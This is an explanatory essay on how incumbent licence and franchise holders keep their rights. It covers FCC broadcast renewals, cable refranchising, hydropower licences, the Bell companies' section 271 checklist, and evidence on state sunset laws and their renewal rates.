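Incumbents continued to win renewal under the full procedure. In *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the court upheld the renewal of RKO General's licence for a Los Angeles station, but stressed that it had not approved a return to the 1970 policy.

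The next important case concerned Cowles, which ran a television station in Daytona Beach, Florida. Cowles had moved its main studio in violation of the rules, and its challenger, Central Florida Enterprises, was stronger on diversification and integration. The FCC renewed the licence because of Cowles's record. In 1978 Judge Wilkey vacated the renewal, finding that the FCC had acted unreasonably and without enough evidence.

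The FCC reconsidered and chose Cowles again, and this time the court agreed. In *Central Florida Enterprises Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), the court accepted renewal expectancy as one factor to weigh with the others, whereas the FCC had previously treated it as a presumption that no challenger could rebut. The better the incumbent's past service, the more the expectancy would count.

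The reasoning had clearly changed, but Cowles kept its licence under both approaches. The judges remarked that no television incumbent had yet lost a comparative renewal challenge, apparently treating WHDH as a special case, and that this implied even the worst stations were too good to replace.

In 1982 the FCC refused to renew the licence of Simon Geller, who ran a classical music radio station in Gloucester, Massachusetts, single-handedly and broadcast almost no news. The appeals court sent the case back in 1984 because the decision was hard to reconcile with earlier ones, although the judges wrote that they had "too long hungered for just one instance" of a proper denial. The FCC then renewed Geller's licence. In 1990 it chose a challenger over the owner of a Chicago television station, but the parties settled and the owner kept the station.

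Congress ended comparative renewal hearings in 1996. Section 309(k) of *Title 47—Telecommunications*, the part of the US Code that covers broadcasting, requires the FCC to renew a licence if three conditions hold for the previous term:

- The station has served the public interest.
- It has committed no serious violations of the law or the FCC's rules.
- Any other violations do not add up to a pattern of abuse.

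The FCC may not consider whether another applicant would serve the public better, and it can accept rival applications only after it has denied the renewal. This gave broadcasters the rule that Pastore proposed in 1969. If a station fails the test, the FCC may renew the licence with conditions or for a shorter term. A licence stays in force while a renewal application is pending.

A station can still lose its licence for misconduct. RKO General, which had defeated its challenger in Los Angeles, lost a Boston television licence because it had not been candid with the FCC, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 1981.

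### Licence review as leverage

Even if the FCC almost never denies a renewal, its control over licences gives it influence over broadcasters. Investigations are expensive, and companies need the FCC's approval to transfer licences when they buy or sell stations.

Brendan Carr became FCC chairman in January 2025 and within days revived complaints about election coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC stations, which the previous chair had just dismissed. He did not revive a challenge to the licence renewal of a Fox station in Philadelphia. In July the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints about bias and to have no diversity programmes.

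That September, Carr suggested that ABC's affiliates could face fines or lose their licences over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Within hours Nexstar, a large station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a merger, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it for several days. Nexstar denied that Carr's comments had influenced its decision. In January 2026 the FCC's staff warned that talk shows could not assume they were exempt from the rule that gives rival candidates equal airtime.

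The next round of television renewals was not due to begin until 2028, so none of this depended on an expiring licence. Section 309(k) protects a station against challengers, but less so against a regulator who can delay a merger or open an investigation. A holder may therefore be almost certain of renewal and still have reason to please the grantor, including on matters unrelated to the licence's purpose.

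### Williamson on unequal bidding

Cable television, water and electricity companies need wires or pipes that would be wasteful to duplicate, so a city usually has one supplier of each. The economist Harold Demsetz proposed in 1968 that companies bid for the exclusive right to serve a city, and that the city choose the one promising the lowest price. Competition for that right would replace later price regulation. Crocker and Masten (1996), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited*, trace the idea to Edwin Chadwick, who suggested in 1859 that contractors could bid to supply water to all of London at a weekly charge per house.

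Richard Posner recommended franchise bidding for cable television, with short contracts so that cities could hold a new auction every few years. In *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), Oliver Williamson disputed that bidding would work well in such industries, an argument he developed in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Many companies may compete on equal terms for the first contract, but by the second auction the winner has advantages that the others lack.

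The incumbent's economic advantage comes from its equipment and experience. Suppose a cable company spends $10 a month per subscriber on running its system. A more efficient rival could run one for $8 but would also have to recover $8 a month for building it. The rival would lose money bidding below $16, whereas the incumbent has already built its system and makes money at any price above $10. The incumbent can therefore win with a bid of $15, although its running costs are 25% higher. Its employees also know things about the local system that a newcomer would have to learn.

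Posner proposed requiring a losing incumbent to sell its equipment to the winner at original cost minus depreciation. Williamson thought this would be hard to carry out. An incumbent that buys from its own subsidiary can inflate the original cost, and it can record ordinary labour as investment. Depreciation is a matter of judgment, and the incumbent knows much more than an outsider about the condition of its cables. Los Angeles had foreseen such disputes and provided for a board of three arbitrators to set the price.

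Officials also have reasons to keep the current company. Replacing it can mean a lawsuit and a difficult transition, and suggests that they chose badly the first time, so they usually prefer to negotiate a compromise. Incumbents can lobby as well. By 1983 the Senate had passed a bill to give existing cable companies "substantial preference" at renewal.

These difficulties depend on how specialized the equipment is. An airline that loses a route can fly its planes elsewhere, so rebidding works better for airlines than for companies with cables under the streets.

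### Seven removals in 3,516 decisions

Mark Zupan's count of cable renewals seems to confirm Williamson's view. Local governments removed the existing operator in 7 of 3,516 refranchising decisions during the 1980s, or 0.2% (cited in Neeman and Orosel, *Contestable Licensing*, 2004).

But a company may keep its franchise because nobody can challenge it, or because it offers good terms to avoid a challenge. To separate these explanations, *Cable Franchise Renewals* (Zupan, 1989) compares renewal contracts with those that other cities were signing for the first time. If incumbents were exploiting their position, the renewal contracts should have been worse for cities.

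The FTC's *Competition, Rate Deregulation and the Commission's Policies* (1990), a staff comment from the US competition agency, quotes Zupan's finding that basic cable prices and prices per channel were statistically no more favorable to operators in franchise renewals than in first awards. Zupan also found that cities had significantly worse terms just before a renewal than just after one. Contracts had fallen behind the market over the years, and renewal brought them roughly up to date on prices, channel capacity, community channels and fees.

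Renewals did some good even though the operator almost never changed. In *The Efficacy of Franchise Bidding Schemes in the Case of Cable Television* (1989), Zupan attributed operators' good behavior to their reputation with other cities and to the city's bargaining power as the only buyer. Robin Prager's study of Massachusetts from 1973 to 1981 likewise found few of the problems Williamson had predicted.

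First awards may be a low standard for judging renewals, though. MIT's lecture notes *Franchise Bidding and CATV* report that the average number of bidders was about five and falling, and that the five largest companies had half the national market by 1990. If those companies were not competing hard for new franchises, a renewal on similar terms could still be a poor deal.

The Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984 then weakened the threat that a cable company would lose its franchise. According to FindLaw's *Cable Franchise Renewal and Local Right of Way Management*, a city has wide latitude in informal negotiations, but if the company uses the formal procedure, the city can refuse renewal only on one of four statutory grounds. The FTC staff point out that these grounds don't include prices or the mix of channels, which subscribers care about most. A company that has broken its agreement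 must also get a chance to correct the breach.

The average charge for basic cable rose by 26% between December 1986 and October 1988, while the number of basic channels rose by 21%. The law that protected renewal also freed most cable companies from price controls, so the increase does not show that protected renewal raised prices.

### How strong the threat has to be

Neeman and Orosel propose a different rule, under which a rival may bid for the franchise in any period and the incumbent may respond. The larger payment wins. If the offers are equal, the regulator keeps an incumbent that has provided good service and replaces one that has not. In their model, the incumbent provides good service because it would otherwise lose the franchise quickly, and so it keeps the franchise forever. Removals can therefore be rare even when the threat of removal is strong.

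The rule depends on good service over a long period being worth more to the holder than poor service over a short one. The same comparison shows why a long fixed term weakens the threat. Suppose that poor service raises the holder's yearly profit by a fraction x, that good service always wins renewal, and that poor service loses it with probability p. If the holder discounts the future at a rate r and each term lasts T years, good service pays only when

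x < p / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

The table gives the largest gain from poor service that the threat can outweigh, at a discount rate of 10%.

| Term | Poor service always loses renewal | Poor service loses one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 302% | 30% |
| 8 years | 87% | 9% |
| 15 years | 31% | 3% |
| 50 years | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of losing a three-year licence can discourage a company from neglecting its service, whereas certain removal at the end of a fifty-year licence hardly matters because it is so far away. A grantor that wants a long term therefore needs another way to enforce good performance during it, such as inspections or fines. This reasoning also assumes that the regulator judges the whole term. If it looks only at the last two years, the holder can improve its service just in time.

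### Hydropower licences

American hydropower licences are long and continue automatically. Under a law first passed in 1920, a private company can hold a licence for a dam for up to fifty years. When the licence expires, the federal government may take over the project on two years' notice. It must pay the company's net investment, up to the project's fair value, plus compensation for damage to any connected property. A rival that wins the new licence pays on the same basis.

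This is close to Posner's proposal for cable systems, but the government appears never to have used its right to take over projects. Congress also gave incumbents an explicit advantage in 1986, when it told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission not to transfer a project because of insignificant differences between competing applications. New licences for existing dams last at least thirty years.

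If the commission has not decided by the expiry date, it issues the incumbent annual licences on the old terms until it does. Electricity generation continues, but the delay can benefit the holder. The city of Tacoma's licence for the Cushman dams in Washington State expired in 1974, and the city did not get a new one until 1998. For those twenty-four years it operated under terms from the 1920s, which had let it divert nearly all the water from a river that the Skokomish Tribe relied on for fish.

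Kerr Dam in Montana did change hands. Its 1985 licence went jointly to a power company and the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes. The company would operate the dam for thirty years, and then the Tribes could buy it. The parties disagreed about the price, as Williamson would have expected, so arbitrators set it at about $18.3 million, and the Tribes took over in September 2015. Because the licence named the successor in advance, the Tribes had three decades to prepare, and nobody had to find a challenger or persuade the commission that the incumbent had failed.

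### Investment and continuity

In the second Daytona Beach case, the FCC gave three reasons for renewal expectancy, and the 1982 opinion accepted them. The reasons were that a challenger might not deliver what it promises, that incumbents will invest more if they expect to stay, and that replacing stations too readily could disrupt the whole industry.

The first reason is valid but limited. Past performance is better evidence than a promise, but this justifies an advantage only for incumbents that have performed well, and the FCC found grounds to renew nearly every incumbent's licence.

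The argument about investment is strongest late in a term. A cable company with three years left will hesitate to install equipment that lasts twelve, unless it expects to be renewed or its successor has to pay for what remains. The argument is weaker at the start of a fifteen-year franchise, because most cable equipment lasted only ten to fifteen years and the company could recover its cost within the first term. Zupan suggested timing renewals for when a system needs rebuilding anyway. The city can then include the new equipment in the franchise terms, and a challenger that has to build from scratch is at less of a disadvantage. This does not work for dams, which can outlast several licences.

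Zupan's comparison of contracts before and after renewal is also evidence against automatic renewal. Cities got better terms when a contract expired and they had to renegotiate, so a company guaranteed renewal on its existing terms would presumably have kept them for longer.

Viewers in Boston seem to have lost little when WHDH-TV gave up its channel in March 1972. The new station, WCVB, became known for producing an unusual amount of local programming. The newspaper *Herald Traveler*, which had relied on WHDH-TV's income, was sold to a competitor within months.

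## How the Bell companies earned release from their line-of-business restrictions

From 1984, a court settlement barred the regional Bell telephone companies from several lines of business. The main restrictions stayed in force until a company proved that it met a stated condition. American broadcast licences have the opposite default, because a broadcaster keeps its licence unless the regulator finds a reason to refuse renewal.

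The Bell companies' release is the fullest historical example of a condition trigger, but the trigger lifted a restriction on local monopolists rather than ending an exclusive right. A company that met the condition gained access to a new market.

### The break-up of AT&T

Before 1984, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, provided most local telephone service in the United States and almost all long-distance service, and made most of their own equipment. The Department of Justice sued AT&T under antitrust law in 1974. The case went to trial in 1981, and about three weeks before the trial would have ended, the two sides settled by agreeing to a consent decree, which a court approves and then enforces.

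The case centered on AT&T's control of local lines. Competing long-distance companies such as MCI could reach customers only through these lines, so AT&T had a reason to give them worse or more expensive connections than it gave itself. The FCC, which regulated AT&T, had little success stopping this. For example, Harold Greene, the judge who oversaw the case, recalls in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1987) that the FCC ordered AT&T's local companies to provide certain connections to MCI in 1971, 1973 and 1974, but that MCI could not offer full long-distance service until 1978, after further court orders.

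The local companies also bought more than 80% of the country's central switches and transmission equipment. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, et al* (1990), they nearly always chose AT&T's own manufacturer, even when competing products were cheaper or better.

AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became part of seven independent regional companies at the start of 1984. It kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses. The regional companies inherited the local lines and, with them, the same opportunity to hold back competitors. Section II(D) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982) therefore barred them from:

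- long-distance service
- information services, such as news or databases supplied over telephone lines
- manufacturing telephone equipment
- almost any other business that was not a regulated natural monopoly

### A test of what a company could do

The Department of Justice wanted the restrictions to last as long as the local monopolies did. Judge Greene considered this too simple, because the Bell companies would be easier to regulate than the old AT&T and would face AT&T as a competitor. He drafted a release clause, section VIII(C), and the parties accepted it. The court would lift a restriction once a Bell company showed "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to "impede competition" in the new market.

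The company therefore had to prove that it lacked the power to harm competitors. Greene emphasized the word "could", so having no intention of harming them was not enough. The restriction stayed if the evidence was inconclusive, but the judge had to lift it if the company proved its case.

The decree also barred AT&T from publishing information electronically over its own lines, but the terms for lifting this ban were easier than those for the Bell companies' restrictions. After seven years AT&T could ask the court to lift the ban, and the court had to agree unless competitive conditions clearly required an extension. If the court was in doubt, it therefore had to release AT&T, whereas the Bell companies would have stayed restricted. Greene lifted AT&T's ban in 1989.

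### One review in twelve years

The Department of Justice promised to report every three years on whether the Bell companies' restrictions were still necessary. For the first report, in 1987, it hired a consultant, Peter Huber, to study the industry. It then recommended lifting most of the restrictions, although it agreed that the companies still had local monopolies. Five years earlier, it had told the court that these monopolies made the restrictions necessary. Greene remarked that AT&T surely had not expected the department to keep its word only while the same officials remained in office.

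About 170 organizations and individuals joined the proceedings, and the court received about 6,000 pages of argument. Greene asked whether the Bell companies still controlled the local lines and, if so, whether they could use that control against competitors in each market. The Bell companies clearly still controlled the lines. About 99.9% of long-distance traffic still passed over the lines of a local monopoly, and the department had found only twenty-four customers in the country who bypassed the Bell companies to reach a long-distance carrier.

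Greene allowed the companies to enter businesses unrelated to telephones and to transmit information that others had produced. He kept the bans on long-distance service, manufacturing and producing information. He thought the local monopolies survived because a second set of wires would cost too much to build, and he expected to lift the remaining bans only when new technology or a new market structure changed this.

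To meet such a condition, a company had to wait for the market to change or persuade the courts to read the test differently. Treating its competitors well was not enough. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit adopted a somewhat easier reading, under which a purely theoretical danger did not justify keeping a company out. The company could "impede competition" only if it would be able to raise prices or restrict output in the new market. But the court upheld the bans on long-distance service and manufacturing.

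The outcome was different for information services because AT&T, the Department of Justice and the Bell companies all agreed to lift the ban. The appeals court held that section VIII(C) applied only when one of the original parties objected. Otherwise, Greene had to approve the change if it was in the public interest. To decide that, he had to ask whether the Bell companies' entry was certain to reduce competition.

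Greene (1991), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc.*, found that about 99% of traffic to final customers still went through the Bell companies' lines. He thought the companies would probably drive competitors out of business and called their promises of sophisticated new services "so much hype". But he could not be certain of the harm, and the appeals court had told him to give weight to the department's views, so he lifted the ban "with considerable reluctance". He suspended his order during an appeal, but the appeals court let it take effect that October.

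Greene's view of the facts had barely changed since 1987. The result changed because doubt now favored the Bell companies.

Hausman, Leonard and Sidak point out in *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?* that litigation over the first review was still going on when the next ones were due, in 1990 and 1993. The second review never happened. By 1996, twelve years after the break-up, no Bell company had won general release from the bans on long-distance service and manufacturing.

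### The fourteen-point checklist

Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act removed legal barriers to local competition, so the exclusive local franchises that many states had granted ended by statute, without a condition trigger. It also required established local companies to let competitors connect to their networks and lease parts of those networks.

But a company that still owned nearly all the local lines could easily delay a competitor. Congress therefore offered the Bell companies a reward for opening their networks. They could immediately sell long-distance service outside their own regions. To sell it to customers in their own regions, they needed approval for each state under section 271 of *Title 47—Telecommunications*:

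1. The company signs an agreement with at least one competitor that serves homes and businesses mainly over its own facilities. If no such competitor asks for access in time, the company can instead offer general terms that the state regulator has accepted or allowed to take effect.
2. The company completes a fourteen-point checklist. For example, competitors must be able to lease the line from the exchange to the customer, use poles and ducts, and connect emergency calls. Customers who switch must be able to keep their telephone numbers.
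3. The company applies to the FCC, which consults the state regulator and the Department of Justice. The department may judge the application by any standard it likes. The FCC must give its advice "substantial weight" but does not have to follow it.
4. The FCC decides within ninety days and explains its decision in writing. It may approve the application only if the company has met the checklist requirements, will follow rules on separating its long-distance business, and would serve the public interest by entering the market.

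Approval also allowed the company to manufacture equipment.

Under the decree, release had depended on a prediction about what a company could do with its monopoly. The checklist mostly concerned what the company was already providing to competitors, so the company could change the outcome through its own work. The FCC could not add or remove checklist items.

Several checklist items required "nondiscriminatory access", and the FCC had to decide what that meant. For some services it asked whether competitors got access in substantially the same time and manner as the Bell company itself, and for others whether the access gave them a meaningful opportunity to compete.

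The public-interest test was vaguer. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Harold W. Furchtgott-Roth* (1999) interpreted it narrowly, so that a company that met the other conditions was entitled to approval unless someone showed that approval would harm the public interest. On a broader interpretation, the test could become a fifteenth checklist item with no fixed content.

### From New York to Arizona

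The FCC refused the first five applications, one each for Oklahoma, Michigan and South Carolina and two for Louisiana. According to the FCC's *Federal Communications Commission Authorizes Bell Atlantic to Provide Long Distance Service* (1999), all five had serious deficiencies.

New York's regulator spent two and a half years reviewing and testing Bell Atlantic, the state's main local telephone company. By then Bell Atlantic had signed more than 75 agreements with competitors (Federal Register, 1999). An independent firm tested the systems competitors used to order lines and services. The process also produced measurable performance standards, with financial penalties if Bell Atlantic's service got worse after approval.

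Bell Atlantic applied to the FCC on 29 September 1999. The Department of Justice thought a few problems remained and suggested either refusing the application or approving it but delaying the start of service until the company had fixed them. Bell Atlantic (1999) announced on 9 November that it had dealt with the department's two concerns. The FCC approved the application by five votes to none on 22 December, six days before the deadline.

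AT&T, which now faced a new competitor, argued in court that Bell Atlantic had failed on two of the fourteen items. The appeals court upheld the approval in 2000 in *AT&T Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, with Judge Tatel writing the opinion.

Once one company had succeeded, others could follow its example. The FCC approved the application for Texas in June 2000, and by September 2002 it had approved applications for fifteen states. It granted the last approval, for Arizona, in December 2003, almost eight years after the Act became law.

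The checklist therefore led to the Bell companies' release within eight years, which the decree had not done in twelve. It was not the only cause, since Congress also gave competitors new rights to use the local networks and ended the state monopolies. Approval was still far from automatic, and the first one took nearly four years.

### What the reward did to local competition

GTE, a local telephone company about the size of an average Bell company, had never belonged to the Bell System. The 1996 Act gave it the same general duty to help competitors as the Bell companies but let it sell long-distance service without meeting section 271. In October 1996 Richard Notebaert, the head of the Bell company Ameritech, pointed out that GTE was already in long distance and asked, "what's their incentive?"

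Mini's *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets* compares how GTE and the Bell companies treated AT&T when it tried to enter local markets. AT&T asked them for access in the same states at nearly the same time, and the same state regulators handled the negotiations. The table covers the 22 states that GTE shared with a Bell company, except that the estimate of GTE's average time also includes Hawaii. A premature lawsuit is one that a company filed before the regulator issued its final order.

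| AT&T's negotiations | Bell companies | GTE |
|---|---|---|
| States with an approved agreement by March 1999 | 20 | 12 |
| Estimated average time to an approved agreement | 462 days | 853 days |
| States with a premature lawsuit by the local company | 3 | 16 |

The Bell companies also offered AT&T better prices, and more competitors entered their territories.

AT&T may have tried harder to enter Bell territories, which tended to be denser and have more business customers, but Mini doubts that this explains the gap. A company with more profitable customers also has more to lose from competition, so without a reward it should resist entry more. In California and Texas, where the two companies' territories were fairly similar, AT&T still reached agreement with the Bell company sooner, by two and six months respectively.

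The study has possible sources of bias. AT&T provided the data and financial support, and Mini's dissertation adviser was Marius Schwartz, the economist who had advised the Department of Justice on section 271. But approval dates and lawsuits are on the public record, and the differences are large. Mini cautions that more cooperation is not always better for society, because a local company may sometimes be right to resist a competitor's demands.

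### What happened to prices after approval

Hausman and colleagues studied how household telephone bills changed after approval in New York and Texas. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change in each state between the second half of 1999 and the second half of 2000 with the change in a similar state without approval. They paired New York with Pennsylvania and Texas with California. Their starting sample for long-distance bills was 3,294 households.

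Hausman and colleagues found that the average long-distance bill fell 8% to 11% relative to the comparison states. Competitors' share of the local market rose significantly. Local bills fell 3% to 7%, but this decrease was not statistically significant.

All three researchers had worked as consultants to the Bell companies, which wanted faster approvals. Two pairs of states are also a small sample, and other differences between the states could affect the results. The increase in local competition is especially hard to interpret because New York and Texas had to open their local markets to win approval, so competitors might have grown there even if the FCC had kept the Bell companies out of long distance.

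If the price estimates are right, the incentive cost customers money each month that the FCC made a company wait. A household that spent $25 a month on long-distance calls would have saved $2 to $2.75 a month after approval. The FCC and the Department of Justice gave this loss little weight. Schwartz expected Bell entry to have little lasting effect on long-distance prices, because that market was already more competitive than the local one.

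### Backsliding after approval

Once a Bell company won approval to offer long-distance service, it lost its main incentive to keep its local network open to competitors. Suppose that opening the network costs the company $100 million a year in local profits, while long-distance service would earn it $150 million, for a net gain of $50 million a year. After approval, the company could keep the long-distance profits and try to recover the $100 million by giving competitors worse service. If regulators would catch it one time in four, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million to outweigh a year's gain.

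Mini adds that approval can make cooperation more expensive for the company. An approved company can sell local and long-distance service as a package, so each customer it loses to a local competitor may cost it more. In a filing, the Department of Justice likewise identified reduced cooperation as the main risk of approving a company too early.

Section 271 let the FCC order corrections, impose penalties, or suspend or revoke an approval. In March 2000, less than three months after winning approval, Bell Atlantic agreed to pay the US Treasury $3 million because its systems had lost track of competitors' orders. The FCC left the approval in place. Suspending it would have disrupted service for customers who had already switched, so suspension was a less credible threat than refusing the original application.

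Section 272 required a Bell company to run its new long-distance business through a separate affiliate, which made it easier to see whether the local company was favoring the affiliate. Under *Title 47—Telecommunications*, most of Section 272's rules lapsed three years after approval unless the FCC extended them. The FCC let them lapse for New York in December 2002. Some duties remained, such as filling competitors' orders for local connections as quickly as the company filled its own.

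The law made release hard to obtain but let several safeguards expire by default. Hausman and colleagues found no early decline in local competition, but their data stop at the end of 2000, when the separate-affiliate rules were still in force.

SBC, one of the regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name, and Verizon, the former Bell Atlantic, bought MCI a few weeks later. Section 271 was only one reason for these changes in the market. Long-distance prices had fallen, many people had switched to mobile phones, and in 2004 a court had struck down some of the rules that let competitors lease the Bell networks.

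### When the holder gains from delay

Section 271 worked partly because the Bell companies could meet the condition and wanted to. They opened their networks, collected evidence that they had done so, and reapplied when the FCC turned them down.

A condition that ends an exclusive right reverses this incentive. If a ferry company has the sole right to carry passengers until a bridge opens, it gains from every month of delay. It might object to the route or dispute whether the bridge is safe. If the company also had to build the bridge, the bridge might never open. A contract that ends one partner's rights when AGI arrives creates a similar conflict over whether AGI has arrived.

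GTE and AT&T both gained from delay. GTE, which earned no reward for cooperating, took almost twice as long as the Bell companies to reach agreements and went to court much more often. AT&T, which benefited from keeping the Bell companies out of long distance, opposed lifting the ban under the decree and challenged the first approval under the new law.

Congress anticipated some of these problems. Long-distance companies might have tried to block a Bell company by never asking for access to its local network, or by asking and then negotiating in bad faith. Congress denied them this veto by letting the Bell company offer general terms.

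Congress also set a hybrid term for a related restriction. Large long-distance companies could not market resold Bell local service together with their own long-distance service in a state until the Bell company there won approval or three years passed, whichever came first. Without the date, a Bell company that applied late would have prolonged the restriction on its competitors. The three years ran out in February 1999, ten months before the FCC first approved a Bell company's application.

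## Sunset clauses in legislation and how often they are renewed

The rules on the Bell companies' long-distance affiliates lapsed after three years because the FCC did not extend them. Critics of sunset clauses say such lapses are rare because legislatures renew almost everything. If so, a clause that makes an exclusive right expire unless renewed would do little to end it.

### How to count renewals

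A renewal rate is the number of renewals divided by the number of expiry dates, and both numbers depend on the counting method. When a law reaches its expiry date, the legislature can renew it unchanged, renew it with amendments, make it permanent or let it lapse. Making a law permanent keeps it in force, as renewal does, but also ends the regular reviews.

The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, shows how much a renewal rate depends on how renewals are counted. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Gersen describes an intense debate and a short extension before Congress renewed most of them in March 2006. Congress made fourteen permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates. It extended those two several times, let them lapse for a day in June 2015, restored them, and let them lapse again in March 2020. The renewal rate was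 therefore 100% in 2006, but by 2020 two of the sixteen provisions had ended.

Some laws are also temporary because nobody expects to need them for long. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, give the example of American pandemic measures, such as a rule that protected volunteer health workers from negligence claims. If a count includes many such laws, the renewal rate will be low, but that is weak evidence of whether legislatures can end a programme with determined supporters.

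No reliable overall renewal rate exists for sunset clauses. The available counts cover particular kinds of law, and the largest concern American state agencies. *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2018) is an extensive empirical study of how temporary laws relate to experimentation and better regulation, and it reported that few such studies existed.

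### State sunset laws since 1976

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976. It gave agencies expiry dates and required a review before each date. Thirty-six states had such laws by 1982, according to research that Underhill and Ayres cite, but a 1990 survey found that twelve had stopped their reviews. The reasons included cost, lobbying by affected groups, little interest from the public and fewer agency closures than expected.

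*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists only five states that had repealed their sunset laws by 2010 and three that never had one: Iowa, Massachusetts and North Dakota. The lower number of repeals may depend partly on how repeal is defined, since a state can keep a sunset law but stop using it. Rhode Island's programme, for example, was inactive. The lists include Wyoming both among the states that repealed their laws and among those that reviewed agencies at the legislature's discretion.

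Texas has one of the best-known sunset programmes. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center, an agency first evaluates itself, and then the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission do their own analysis. The commission holds public hearings and recommends whether to continue, reform or abolish the agency. If the legislature does not act, the agency closes. The commission reviewed 13 entities in 2024 and 2025.

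Baugus and Bose collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, mostly from between 2005 and 2014:

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Washington | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Hawaii | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 48 | 0 | 0% |
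| Total | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio accounts for most of the closures because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share of agencies closed falls to 11%. The eleven states are not a random sample, but the figures suggest that an ordinary agency under review has around a nine in ten chance of surviving.

Of the fifteen review reports that Baugus and Bose examined more closely, twelve led to renewal, seven of them with significant changes or recommendations. Two led to abolition, and the legislature postponed the remaining decision. Baugus and Bose describe this sample as suggestive rather than scientific.

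Abolishing a regulatory board can leave the underlying restriction in place. Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal, after a 2002 review found too few licence holders to pay for a separate board. The review also recommended that the state keep regulating the work, and Maryland gave the job to a committee under its nursing board. A count of terminated boards would therefore include this one, although electrologists were still regulated.

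### Savings and economic growth

A Nevada study estimated that sunset reviews saved Texas $783.7 million over the 27 years to 2009, at a cost of $28.6 million. That is about $27 saved for every dollar spent, but only $29 million a year, or roughly $1.50 per resident. Baugus and Bose cite this estimate alongside a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, which found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. The two findings are compatible, because savings this small would hardly be visible in a state's total budget.

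Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, report a far larger effect on the economy as a whole. They used about sixty years of state data, starting in 1963, and two methods:

- A difference-in-differences comparison between states that adopted sunset laws and states that had not done so gave an increase of $14,000 in yearly output per person, or 59.8%. It relies on the assumption that, after adjusting for known differences, both groups would otherwise have grown alike.
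- The synthetic control method compares one state with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before the change. Only Tennessee showed a robust effect, of about $3,000 per person.

Tennessee's 1991 sunset law covers individual regulations as well as agencies. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, new rules there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them.

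Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives a lower figure of 27%, or about $9,000 per person, within ten years of adoption. The average effect is meaningfully smaller without the states that lack a good match. The gains level off after about five years, which Quandt interprets as a one-time clearing of the backlog, in which the first reviews remove the least useful agencies and the rest learn how to survive.

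An increase of 27% to 60% is too large to be a believable effect of reviewing state agencies. It would put sunset laws among the most successful economic policies ever adopted, even though most reviews left the agency in place and the savings in Texas came to $1.50 per person. The states that adopted these laws probably differed from the others in ways the comparison did not capture. For instance, incomes in the late 1970s depended heavily on oil prices and on migration to the South and West. The result for Tennessee is more plausible, but it concerns only one state.

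Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, which urges states to adopt sunset provisions in its *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process*. Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, which makes software for reviewing regulations. These affiliations do not invalidate the study, and Quandt and Jones have published their data and code. The idea of a one-time clearance also fits the history of the state programmes, several of which lost support after the first round of reviews.

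### Whether a sunset wins over opponents

Legislators often add a sunset clause to get a disputed bill passed. Opponents have less to lose from a law that will end in five years, and they get another chance to defeat it. Underhill and Ayres cite Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's study of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. About 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the others. Some of this gap must come from other differences between the bills. Using a statistical model, Fagan and Bilgel estimate that a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of passing by about 60%, compared with a difference of 160% in the raw figures.

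To see whether a sunset changes people's minds, Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment in 2019 with 1,639 American adults. Each participant read about one proposed health law, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. It also had one of three endings:

- no expiry date
- expiry after five years unless Congress renewed the law
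- expiry after five years unless the federal health department certified that the law had worked.

Adding a sunset did not increase support overall. Either kind of sunset made liberals more willing to accept a conservative law, but neither made conservatives more willing to accept a liberal one. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is uncertain because the researchers had not predicted it and the study was too small to give reliable results for each political group. Liberals also rated the goals of both laws as more important. Participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and members of Congress may respond differently.

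Participants who read about a sunset clause also thought Congress was less likely to keep the law if it proved ineffective. People seem to take an expiry date as some assurance that a bad law will end. If legislatures renew laws without checking how well they worked, opponents who drop their objections in exchange for a sunset clause gain little protection.

### Five-year reviews of anti-dumping duties

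Trade law has a real counterpart to the certificate in the experiment. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price at home. A country can impose an extra duty on dumped imports that harm its own producers. Since 1995, WTO rules have required members to end each duty after five years unless a review finds that dumping and injury would likely continue or return without it.

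In the United States, the Department of Commerce decides whether dumping is likely, and the International Trade Commission decides whether it would injure American producers. The duty continues only if both say yes. It ends if no American producer responds when the review opens; otherwise, it stays in force until the review is finished.

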